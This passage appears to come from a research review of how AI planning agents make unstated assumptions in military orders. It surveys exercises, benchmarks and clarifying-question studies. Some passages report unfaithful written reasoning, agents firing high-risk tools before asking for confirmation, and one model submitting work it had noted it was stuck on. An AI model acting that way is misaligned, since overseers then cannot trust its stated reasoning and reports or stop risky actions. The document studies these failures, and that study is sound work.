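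Models often gave a full answer before they had all the information. In programming and maths conversations, the average score was 30.9 out of 100 when the first answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. An early answer should not have lowered the score, because the model could try again after each new fact and Laban and colleagues counted its best attempt. They think the early answers contained assumptions that the models failed to withdraw when the facts contradicted them. Since the models chose when to answer, harder tasks may explain part of the difference.

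The length of the answers supports their explanation. In several tasks, a model's last attempt was 20 to 300 per cent longer than its answer to the complete instruction. Even correct programs were 27 per cent longer, as if the model had kept adding to an old draft instead of starting again.

The best evidence comes from a test in which a final message told GPT-4o that its earlier answers were wrong and listed every requirement. The model's average score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it averaged 90.9 when given the same list in a new conversation. It had every fact it needed in both cases, but the conversation before the list was different.

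Newer models have the same weakness. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 of these tasks. Average accuracy was 91.7 per cent when the whole task came in one message and 55.4 per cent when it was spread over several turns. Some models lost little accuracy on programming tasks, where GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96 to 93 per cent. But on requests that required it to call software tools, it fell from 86.5 to 41.4 per cent, and a planning agent depends heavily on such calls.

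Chen and colleagues also had the user propose a change and then reject it. Although this should have made no difference, average accuracy dropped by a further 8.1 points, and the new errors often contained the rejected proposal. If an officer raises the idea of using a second engineer company and then decides against it, the agent may still put the company into the plan. A reviewer would see an assumption that nobody made, even though it could be traced to the transcript.

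Developers may be able to fix much of this. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five small open models to give the answers they would have given to the complete instruction, and reports that this largely closes the gap. Until planning agents are trained this way, a staff that gets a late answer from brigade would do better to add it to a complete order and give that to the agent in a new session than to have the agent amend its plan. Laban and colleagues give ordinary users similar advice.

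### An agent's account of its own premises

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a commander might hope to find their assumptions there. Written reasoning is called faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Unfaithful reasoning can leave out a premise that shaped the plan or give a reason that had no influence on it.

In Du and Hu's experiments, the models' hidden states contained a usable signal that a question had no answer, but the models answered anyway. They almost never wrote phrases such as "I cannot" or "I do not know". If a model's text can leave out something that its hidden states contain, an empty list of assumptions is poor evidence that the agent made none.

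Invented reasons are harder to spot. If an officer asks an agent why its finished plan puts the battalion on the far bank, the model generates an explanation from the order, the plan and anything else in its context. The explanation may be sensible, and an outside analyst using RAND's method might reach the same one, but neither explanation is a record of how the agent made the choice. The agent's explanation is still useful for finding out what the plan depends on, though less so for predicting what the agent will do with the next order.

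Researchers can test whether an agent's explanation is faithful by changing a detail that should not affect the plan, then checking both the plan and the explanation. For example, they could give an agent the Route Blue order with two equally suitable engineer companies in the unit list, then reverse the list. If the agent always picks whichever company is listed first but says it chose that company for its equipment, the explanation is unfaithful. None of the studies described here ran such a test on plans.

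A staff can also compare an agent's stated assumptions with its actions. The harness can log every search, every file the agent opened and every unit it entered in a timetable. If the agent looked up crossing sites before anyone had told it to cross, it was already assuming something about the river, even if it didn't list that assumption.

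## Reports from military exercises and headquarters

Officers have used language models for planning in training exercises, classrooms and at least one working headquarters, and some have published accounts of what went wrong. These accounts concern real staff work, but few include counts or comparisons. They are also biased, because officers can report only the errors they noticed, and unstated assumptions are easy to miss. The absence of such assumptions from an account is therefore weak evidence that the model made none.

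### Errors that a brigade staff caught

Three staff officers of the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade describe the most detailed case in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In a 2026 exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, their staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each, which they think is much faster than most brigades manage. They used several AI tools, which they do not name. One extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, and another drafted material for mission analysis. For the first draft of an order, the lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through the operation for twenty minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Half an hour later, a tool had turned the transcript into a draft in the Army's format.

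The section chiefs, who head the specialist parts of the staff, found several kinds of error in the tools' output. Some units had the wrong designations, and some phase lines (lines on the map that commanders use to coordinate movement) were the wrong way round. The tools had also invented plausible names for control measures (the general term for such lines, points and areas) that were not in the original order, and some calculated travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The officers warn that any of these errors could have led troops to fire on their own side or miss a rendezvous.

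The errors involve three of the four gaps (available forces, boundaries and timing) but not purpose, probably because the brigade did not let the tools decide the commander's intent or develop courses of action. The plans officer, operations officer and commander did that work by hand, so the tools had fewer gaps to fill than a planning agent would.

Each error could have come from an unstated assumption, but also from a more ordinary mistake in arithmetic. Suppose a convoy has to travel 30 kilometres. At 20 kilometres an hour it needs 90 minutes, at 15 it needs 120, and at 12 it needs 150. A tool that assumed 20 without saying so, when the right speed was 15 or 12, would be wrong by 30 or 60 minutes, the same range as the errors the brigade found. But a tool that used the right speed and made a mistake in the division could be wrong by just as much.

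| Error | If the tool filled a gap | If it made another kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit designation | Nobody had said which unit, so the tool picked one | The transcription software misheard the number |
| Invented control-measure name | The plan needed a line that nobody had named | The tool garbled a name from the division's order |
| Phase lines reversed | The speaker named both lines but not their sequence | The tool swapped two lines it had been given correctly |
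| Wrong travel time | Nobody had given a speed or mentioned halts | The tool made an arithmetic error |

Separating the two explanations requires comparing the error with everything the tool received, including the transcript, the division's order and the tool's instructions. If the correct detail was there, the tool miscopied or ignored it; otherwise, the tool supplied its own. Running the tool again with the missing detail added would help to confirm that the gap caused the error. The three officers do not publish the material needed for such a check. They had little reason to make one during the exercise, since the section chiefs had to correct the error whatever its cause.

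How to prevent the next error depends on what caused this one. Telling the tool to list its assumptions could reveal a speed it had assumed, but would not fix its arithmetic. Software that compared the draft with the division's order would catch reversed phase lines, but would miss an assumed speed if the order never mentioned speed. The ordinary explanations are also worth taking seriously. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted a commercial Palantir platform to write battalion courses of action and found that it had trouble interpreting data and gave inconsistent outputs.

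The brigade's officers credit their colleagues' refusal to trust unchecked output, but they don't report how many errors the section chiefs caught and had no way to count those the chiefs missed. A unit could estimate its catch rate, the d in the earlier comparison, by planting ten wrong assumptions in a draft and counting how many its section chiefs find.

During the exercise, the brigade's executive officer had an AI tool generate awkward questions about the plan, which may have helped to expose assumptions. One example was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. A question like that brings out a premise about timing that the staff may never have written down, much as RAND's method does. The officers found the questions useful but do not report which assumptions the questions uncovered.

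### How long a bad premise survives in a team

In a game at the Army War College, a team of officers worked with an AI system's plan for thirty minutes before realising that it did not account for limits on resources. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the game, a Pacific campaign played on 18 July 2025. The team used Donovan, a planning system from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start, and the team asked it for a solution as soon as it was allowed to. The plan looked sound, and even after the players realised what was missing, one of them deferred to Donovan: "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

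This case concerns available forces, but its cause is as uncertain as the causes of the brigade's errors. Wilcox and Metcalf do not say whether the players had told Donovan about the limits, so it either disregarded them or, if it had not been told, assumed without saying so that the resources would be available. GPT-4o may also have miscalculated, since Wilcox and Metcalf report that earlier trials with Army staff in U.S. Northern Command had found language models unreliable at computation and at reasoning about geography.

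Whatever the cause, the players eventually caught the mistake. The earlier formula for stated assumptions treats the cost of correction, r, as fixed. In the game, r grew as the players built on the plan, and finding a mistake late can be nearly as bad as never finding it. The player's defence of the plan also suggests that an officer who regards the tool's output as already checked has little reason to look for assumptions in it.

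In a crisis exercise on 1 July 2025, students on a course for Army strategists had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither the students nor the AI tool Donovan brought it up. The lead facilitator noticed, and remarked that students had stopped addressing Taiwan once it became less prominent in the news. Dewar's advice to show a list of assumptions to an outsider fits this case well, because the facilitator was not one of those writing the proposals.

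Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models cannot make the kind of inference needed in unprecedented situations. One exercise with one model is too little evidence for that, and they call their evidence anecdotal. Donovan might have named Taiwan if someone had asked it which countries the proposals overlooked. The exercise does show that a tool given the same material as a staff can overlook the same things.

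Reviewers may also be least able to catch a bad premise where they rely on AI most. In the 2024–25 academic year, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave some students a language-model tool in four of its five planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, found from surveys and usage data that students used it mostly in the early steps, especially mission analysis. They also used it more when they worked outside their speciality. An Army artillery officer, for instance, was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. He would probably have spotted an unrealistic assumption about guns more readily than one about fuel.

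Chapa and Cantu did not count errors or assumptions, so this risk is an inference from how the students used the tool. In the largest exercise, many students worked in their own field, tended to find the tool's answers redundant, and often preferred to ask one another. Chapa and Cantu recommend requiring teams to use AI to test their assumptions at fixed points in the planning process.

### Priorities that nobody had set

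Planners at U.S. Forces Japan used language models in live work on the command's long-term campaign plan. Denzel (2026), one of those planners, draws on that experience in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*. The team worked largely on classified networks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, accessed through the Maven Smart System, and experimented with other models through the Ask Sage service.

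The planners had difficulty defining the command's purpose. It has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, and these jobs compete for resources. When the planners asked for a single account of the command's role, the models produced one that was well organised and easy to defend. But each version failed at some point, usually because it ranked one role below another when nobody had decided that it should. Denzel complains more broadly that AI makes balanced plans easy to produce, so a staff can present one before its commander has chosen what matters most. He says he has seen staffs accept a coherent AI recommendation in place of a decision.

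A plan that gives four objectives equal weight assumes that they matter equally. This assumption about purpose is easy to overlook because equal weighting doesn't look like a choice. Most of the gaps in the Route Blue order are different, because brigade knows the answer and the agent only has to ask. In Japan, the commander still had to decide, and a clarifying question would have been useful for prompting that decision.

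Since a new version took little effort, the planners used the models to generate several and looked at where each one failed. They concluded that no single account would work, and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities. A battalion could do something similar with the Route Blue order by having its agent write one plan to protect a withdrawal and another to trap the enemy. The differences between the two plans would show the commander which parts depend on the missing purpose.

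Denzel's account covers one headquarters and includes no comparison with plans written without AI. He acknowledges that human staffs also produce balanced plans that avoid hard choices, so AI may have made an old habit easier without making it worse.

### The Air Force trials

The Air Force has compared AI tools with human planners in a series of trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second trial, DASH-2, in 2025, six companies and one in-house team built tools that matched weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a general on the programme as saying that the tools generated ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to write three. But some of the AI-generated plans would not have worked because of subtle faults, such as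 not including the right kind of sensor for the weather.

The general attributed such faults to the schedule, saying the developers had only two weeks and could not build in every factor. If so, the gap was in the software, not an order. A program with no rule connecting sensors to weather treats the weather as irrelevant in every plan, however carefully the commander words the task. This assumption resembles the defaults that agents adopt from the forms and pages they work with.

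A single missing factor can also affect many plans. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official account of DASH-2, Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. In one case, one change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. This would have removed at least two-thirds of the errors, so most of them had a common cause. Henley says the software was as accurate as human planners, which is more favourable than the general's account. Both could be right if the human plans had as many faults.

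The third trial, DASH-3, produced the best result for AI in any of these reports. Seven teams built tools to generate courses of action for problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met the same standard. The organisers monitored the outputs for hallucinations (false or irrelevant content) and observed none.

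This is good evidence that software can plan better than people under some conditions, but the Air Force colonel in charge explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the conditions favoured the software. The organisers deliberately gave the human participants unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The results also compare the best of several tools (97 per cent) with the human planners as a group (48 per cent). None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model.

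The most important condition in DASH-3 for silent assumptions is how much the participants were told. Both the people and the tools received about 20 pages of material, including the commander's intent and tables of how well each weapon performs. The company behind the best tool had also standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written descriptions for its software. This work requires deciding what ambiguous sentences mean, so people may have filled some of the gaps before the tool began. DASH-3 therefore shows what good software can do with thorough instructions and careful preparation, but it did not test the same tool with the intent or the list of available aircraft missing.

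The tools may not have been agents. Henley calls the DASH-2 tools microservices, small programs that each do one job within a larger system. Their output of 6,000 solutions an hour, more than one a second, suggests a program that searches through combinations of weapons and targets more than a language model writing plans in prose, but this is only an inference. In discussing DASH-3, the colonel mentioned language models as a source of hallucinations without saying which tools used them. A search program's assumptions are largely fixed in advance because it can act only on the inputs its developers gave it, whereas a language model's can vary between runs. The trials continued in 2026, when a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers, according to *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026).

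### Counting assumptions in mission analysis

DASH measured whether plans would work, while the Army's Command and General Staff College studied mission analysis. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and a student at the college, reports that fourteen students took about five hours to do the analysis with minimal help from AI. Two others used agents they had built on Palantir's Vantage platform with models equivalent to GPT-4.1. They finished in two hours, including an hour to set up the agents.

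The comparison used the fourteen students' brief as the standard, and an exact match would score 100 per cent. The agents' brief scored 60 per cent, or 90 per cent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams. This measure is poorly suited to finding hidden assumptions, because leaving out a premise that the students also left out would not lower the agents' score, while stating one that the students had missed would.

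The article claims that AI "surfaced hidden assumptions" and challenged human biases, but gives neither a count nor an example. The claim may well be true, since an agent that reads the whole order and then lists assumptions could easily include some that a tired student left out. To test it, the college could publish both lists, mark the entries that appear on only one, and have experienced planners judge which entries were valid and which were necessary.

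The clearest failure was that the agents' brief lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, which the students traced to gaps in their instructions to the agents. By leaving these elements out, the agents treated their instructions as complete. The agents were also arranged like the chain of headquarters in which an assumption can turn into a fact. One agent did most of the analysis, a second handled intelligence, and a third combined their work. A fourth wrote the slides from those results without access to the original order.

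Scale AI, the company behind Donovan, has since measured how well models do mission analysis. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence summaries and lists of forces. The documents were deliberately incomplete, and some contradicted each other. Each model was told to write a mission analysis of at most 3,000 words and to keep assumptions separate from facts. Where the documents lacked information, it was to state the gap or record a labelled assumption. Another model then marked each analysis against requirements written by planning experts, who had also listed specific mistakes to watch for.

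The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. The table shows pooled results for sixteen of the models on four parts of the brief.

| Part of the brief | Requirements met | Listed mistakes made |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 71.9% | 21.2% |
| Assumptions | 42.3% | 29.3% |
| Known facts | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Forces and resources | 40.9% | 28.4% |

The models were good at repeating limits stated in the documents but much worse at identifying the assumptions a plan needed, even though the instructions asked for them. One listed mistake was treating a moderate-confidence assessment of Iranian involvement as a confirmed fact, which later planners would probably not test.

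The mistake rates may be too high. Four qualified planners checked a sample of the marking, and a majority of them found the listed mistake in about 7 of 42 cases, while the marking model found it in about 19. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a confusing scoring convention, in which a "pass" meant that the mistake was present, and they corrected thirteen items before the main test. Most models also scored higher without the length limit, so they may have left out some of the missing material for lack of space.

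Unlike the brigade's account, the published documents let readers check where an error came from. In one crisis, a table names seven governments that have offered help or agreed to receive refugees. Claude Opus 5 cited the paragraph containing the table three times but wrote only of "willing regional partners", and listed as an assumption that they would share the work once terms were agreed. The names were in the documents, so the model omitted information it had been given rather than filling a gap. An officer who saw only the brief could easily have thought that nobody had yet identified the partners.

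MA-Bench has no human-written briefs for comparison, so the 42.3 per cent does not show that models are worse than officers at listing assumptions. It also lacks a complete version of each set of documents, which would show how much of the trouble came from the gaps. But it partly answers the objection that military reports describe obsolete models. The War College used GPT-4o and the staff college used equivalents of GPT-4.1, both several generations old by December 2026. MA-Bench tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, which made the fewest listed mistakes but still averaged 3.1 per brief.

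### Removing information from military scenarios

No published experiment appears to have deleted a chosen detail from a military order and recorded whether an agent asked about it, stated an assumption or silently guessed. The closest is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which deleted sentences at random from 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Nine models then recommended what to do, and three language models scored the recommendations on choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops.

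The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 out of 1 with the full scenario, 0.82 with 20 per cent of the information removed, 0.74 with 40 per cent removed and 0.52 with 60 per cent removed. Small losses did little harm, possibly because the remaining sentences repeated the missing information or because it did not affect the decision. Li and colleagues report that when more than 40 per cent was removed, the models did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. They tended to rely on whatever simple facts remained. For example, a model that had troop numbers but not the terrain or the location of civilians might decide by comparing troop numbers alone.

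This resembles what agents do with incomplete civilian tasks, but it is weaker evidence about orders. Random deletion removes important and trivial sentences alike, so the scores cannot show whether a missing purpose does more harm than a missing deadline. The models answered a single prompt and had no tools and no commander to consult. The sample prompt was an instruction to draft a detailed plan, and the scoring gave no points for asking a question. Li and colleagues do not report how many responses asked for information or stated an assumption.

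Models can add unsupported premises even when nothing has been removed. Li and colleagues reprint a plan by DeepSeek-V3.2 for government troops who must reopen a supply route in a besieged capital. The plan turns 250 ordinary infantrymen into sniper teams, which Li and colleagues criticise as unrealistic. It also relies on a captured rebel radio to send the enemy false orders. In the scenario, the rebels use commercial radios, but the government's listed equipment does not include a captured one, though nothing rules it out. The published critique does not mention the captured radio.

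## Trials of agents that ask before acting

The models in WARBENCH had nobody to consult, and agents that asked questions in AM-Bench got no reply. In other trials, agents do get answers, so researchers can measure how much asking helps and how often agents fail to ask. Nearly all of these trials use civilian computer tasks, and the "user" who answers is usually another language model that can see the complete task.

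### How much an answer restores

*AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real reports of software faults that human reviewers had judged complete enough to act on. GPT-4o summarized each report, keeping its technical terms but dropping most of the detail, such as error messages and pieces of code. Agents then tried to repair the software with the full report, only the summary, or the summary and a simulated user who had the full report and knew which files needed changing. When asked about anything else, the simulated user replied that it did not have the information.

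In the main comparison, the instructions required agents to ask. All six models repaired more faults when they could ask than with the summary alone. The largest relative gain was 74 per cent, which would take an agent from 20 repairs in 100 to about 35. But every model did worse than it had with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached about 80 per cent of their full-report scores, and Llama 3.1 reached 54 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 61 per cent, because it was much better than Sonnet 3.5 with the full report but only slightly better with a summary and answers (41.8 per cent of faults repaired, compared with 39.6).

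An agent benefits from asking only if it detects the gap, asks a question that draws out the missing detail, and uses the answer. Qwen 3 Coder often failed at the last step. After the user told it which files to change, it searched the code for them again. It repaired 40.2 per cent of faults when it had obtained the file locations and 47.6 per cent when it had not, although these were different faults and may have differed in difficulty. A planning agent with the same habit might ask brigade which engineers it will get, then ignore the answer and choose from the unit list.

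*LHAW* covers longer tasks and tests whether each missing detail matters. A language model first splits a complete task into removable pieces, then rates how badly the task would suffer without each one and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers delete one or two pieces, favouring those that are important and hard to guess, and run agents on the shortened task several times. They class a missing detail as critical if every run fails and harmless if the agents still reliably succeed. A staff could do the same with an old order by deleting one line at a time and seeing which deletions change the plan.

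*LHAW* gave its agents a tool, ask_user, that sent questions to a simulated user. On 100 tasks that required several software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on all the complete versions, on 47 per cent of the incomplete versions without ask_user, and on 78 per cent with it. Asking added 13.2 percentage points when one piece of information was missing and 41.9 when two were.

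Giving agents a tool for asking questions did not always improve their results. On 100 incomplete programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of runs, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 per cent of runs and its success rate did not improve, though it had started higher, at 79 per cent.

### Deciding whether to ask

The models in AMBIG-SWE almost never asked questions without an instruction to do so. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either the full report or the summary, along with one of three instructions. The mildest told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, the next told it to check that it had everything it needed before proceeding, and the strongest told it that questions were critical to success. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of full reports on which the agent asked needlessly,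 and the second is the percentage of summaries on which it failed to ask.

| Model | May ask | Must check first | Questions are critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 / 44 | 10 / 42 | 3 / 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 / 81 | 24 / 9 | 36 / 10 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0 / 97 | 2 / 90 | 6 / 66 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30 / 31 | 8 / 83 | 4 / 94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 / 57 | 95 / 9 | 93 / 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

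A stronger instruction changed how often most of these models asked but didn't make them much better at telling a full report from a summary. Llama went from asking about half the time to asking almost always. DeepSeek-V2 asked less the more it was urged to ask, and Qwen never asked. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds under the strongest instruction. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so some of the questions counted as missed may have come later. A headquarters that adds "ask if anything is unclear" to its agent's instructions still has to test how that sentence affects its model.

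Another approach is to have the agent rate how much a request leaves open before each action. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the agent to use a scale from 0 (exactly one correct solution) to 1 (critical details missing), and the agent must ask for clarification if its rating reaches a set threshold. A commander could set a low threshold for crossing the river and a high one for the supply trucks' route. This would not help if the agent failed to notice a gap, because its rating would be low.

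In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster tested a pair of agents on shortened versions of the same 500 fault reports. One agent reads and edits the code, while the other checks the record of that work for signs that the request lacks something. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair repaired 69.4 per cent of faults, compared with 61.2 per cent for a single agent that could also ask questions. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article for programmers, reports that the paper also found repair rates of 54.8 per cent with no questions and 70.4 per cent with the full reports. The single agent therefore made up about 40 per cent of the drop caused by the missing details, and the pair made up about 94 per cent.

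The article's figures suggest that the gain came from asking questions rather than from having a second agent. The pair asked nothing on 31.2 per cent of the tasks, and on those it repaired 76.9 per cent of faults, almost the same as the 77.6 per cent repaired by the agent that asked no questions. On the tasks where the pair did ask, the totals imply that it repaired about 66 per cent, compared with about 44 per cent for the other agent. The pair was also good at recognising which tasks did not need questions.

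This qualifies the earlier doubt about using a second copy of a model as a reviewer. The copy may well misread "east of the river" in the same way as the first, but it can apparently still flag the phrase as needing explanation if that is its only task. Su and Cardie's models were also better at recognising ambiguity when prompted to look for it.

The result is less impressive for two reasons. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that many models have memorised problems from this collection of faults, so an agent may fill some gaps from memory, which it could not do with a new brigade order. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that the method from *Ask or Assume?* often missed necessary questions on ClarifyCodeBench. Its own method collects a wide range of possible questions, then discards the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, this method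 best balanced asking necessary questions against avoiding unnecessary ones for all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent cannot always ask everything at the start, because some gaps appear only once it begins work. "Engineers will support" looks clear until the agent opens the unit list and finds two engineer companies. Elfeki and colleagues built HiL-Bench to test how agents handle gaps like this. They took programming and database tasks that strong models could usually complete, and human experts inserted three to five "blockers" into each. A blocker is a detail that is missing, ambiguous or contradicted elsewhere, and that the agent cannot look up or reasonably guess. In one database task, for example, the agent must find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told how short a stop must be to count as quick.

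The agent has a tool called ask_human, which returns the answer if a question targets a blocker and otherwise returns only "irrelevant question". To show that the blockers emerged during the work, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases. It found 11 per cent of the blockers, compared with 63 per cent when it could explore the databases. Asking every question about an order in one early message, which looked best in the earlier calculation, would therefore leave many gaps to be found later.

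HiL-Bench scores questions with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking:

> Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Suppose an agent asks five questions about the Route Blue order. Three settle the purpose, the deadline and the boundary, and the other two are about things the order already makes clear. The agent never asks about the engineers, the fourth gap. Its precision is 3/5 = 0.6, its recall is 3/4 = 0.75, and its Ask-F1 is 0.9/1.35, or about 0.67. An agent that covers all four gaps but asks 40 questions, only four of them relevant, has a precision of 0.1, a recall of 1 and an Ask-F1 of about 0.18.

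Ask-F1 is less suitable for orders in one respect, because an agent that asks only about the purpose scores 0.4 even though the answer may settle most of the other gaps. Elfeki and colleagues excluded such cases by requiring that the answer to one blocker reveal nothing about the others.

The table shows their results. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Tasks | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
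|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Programming | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
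| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |

The pass rates are low partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent that finds 62 per cent of blockers would find all four in a task only 15 per cent of the time (0.62⁴) if each were independent. The researchers also kept only tasks that models almost always failed without asking. Recall is more informative about agents in general, and no model found even 40 per cent of the blockers in the programming tasks. Elfeki and colleagues think this is because programming has so many common conventions that a model can always find a plausible default. Military planning also has many conventions, which is a reason to expect recall there to be closer to the low programming figures.

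When they failed, the GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without detecting a gap, while Claude Opus 4.6 more often detected a gap but did not act on it. In 45 per cent of the failures that the researchers classed as problems of alignment with the task, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway, a warning that a commander would not have found in the GPT models' reasoning.

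### Risky actions taken instead of questions

In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents ask before they do something dangerous. They inserted faults into requests to operate computers, databases and online services. Some requests hid the user's goal, while others rested on a false premise, lacked a necessary value or had ambiguous wording. The agents could ask for a value, offer the user a choice, request confirmation of a risky step or report that they could not continue.

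On tasks that involve high-risk tools, an agent passes the safety measure if it asks an effective question before using such a tool, or never uses one. On the computer and database tasks, agents passed nearly 60 per cent of the time when the goal was unclear, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the request had a false premise or lacked a value. In the other 71 per cent, they used the tool first. Not all of these actions did harm, and some may have been what the user wanted, but the agents had a specific way to ask for confirmation and mostly did not use it. Ji and colleagues' agents similarly did not respond to warnings about live systems, so there is little reason to trust an agent to pause unprompted before it sends engineers to demolish a bridge.

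Letting agents ask questions could also make them perform worse. On the computer and database tasks, it helped every model, adding 11 to 24 points when a value was missing. On tasks that used online services, success rates fell, with a drop of about 25 points when the wording was ambiguous. Bao and colleagues found two causes in the logs. Some agents stopped formatting their commands correctly after a conversation with the user. Others gave up because they took an ordinary error message from the service as a sign that the request was hopeless. A planning agent that sends its output to other military software could have the same trouble, so a trial should check whether its files still load after it has asked a question.

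### Too many questions

The main objection to agents that ask is that they will ask too often, and in these trials some models did. When the instructions encouraged it to check, Llama 3.1 asked about more than 90 per cent of reports that lacked nothing. In HiL-Bench, 72 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's questions on programming tasks were off target. GPT-5.2 asked in 97 per cent of runs on *LHAW*'s tool-using tasks. A language model that reviewed its questions found needless clarification in 38 per cent of the runs where it asked, compared with 8 to 22 per cent for the other models.

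More questions do not necessarily bring better results. In *Ask or Assume?*, the two-agent system repaired 69.4 per cent of faults with either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.6. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, the Claude version asked questions on 68.8 per cent of tasks, averaging 3.06 when it asked, while the Kimi version did so on 87 per cent, averaging 8.71, which works out to about 2.1 and 7.6 questions per task overall. At those rates, if ten battalions each used such an agent on one order, brigade would get about 21 questions with Claude and 76 with Kimi.

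An agent that asks many questions can still fail to ask about what matters. The reviewer in *LHAW* found that GPT-5.2 had failed to clarify something important in 21 per cent of the runs in which it asked questions. An officer who has answered six questions from an agent could easily conclude, wrongly, that nothing else was missing.

Agents can avoid some of the excess questions. The Claude Sonnet models in AMBIG-SWE explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0 questions and Qwen 3 Coder 6.0, but they obtained nearly the same amount of information. DeepSeek-V2 asked for technical details that the user often did not know. A planning agent should likewise read brigade's annexes before asking where the boundary runs, and it should phrase the question in terms of what the commander wants rather than how the planning software stores a boundary.

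Instructions can also change how often an agent asks questions. *LHAW* ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different descriptions of the user. When the instructions described a supervisor who was sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average progress score rose by 25.6 points. When they described a busy executive to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions were associated with 8.9 extra points, or 0.06 each, compared with an average of 0.13 per question for the busy executive. A staff could use such an instruction to protect its commander's time, but it would lose some useful questions along with the needless ones.

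Over-asking is a good reason to measure and limit needless questions, but a weak reason to prevent questions altogether. Under the earlier rule, the river crossing is still worth asking about even if the agent also asks a needless question about fuel.

### Training an agent to ask

Instructions work unevenly, so several groups have tried to change the model itself. The image study by Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues has the most fully described method. The agent, Qwen3-8B, helps a user to describe a picture. Training runs as follows:

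1. A language model breaks a detailed description of a photograph into separate facts, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?"
2. It hides between one and 15 of these facts, with a preference for important ones, and writes a natural request from the rest.
3. The agent asks one question for each hidden fact. A simulated user who has the full description answers only what the agent asks and volunteers nothing.
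4. The agent writes a final description. A judge checks it for the hidden facts, and the agent's reward is the share that it recovered.
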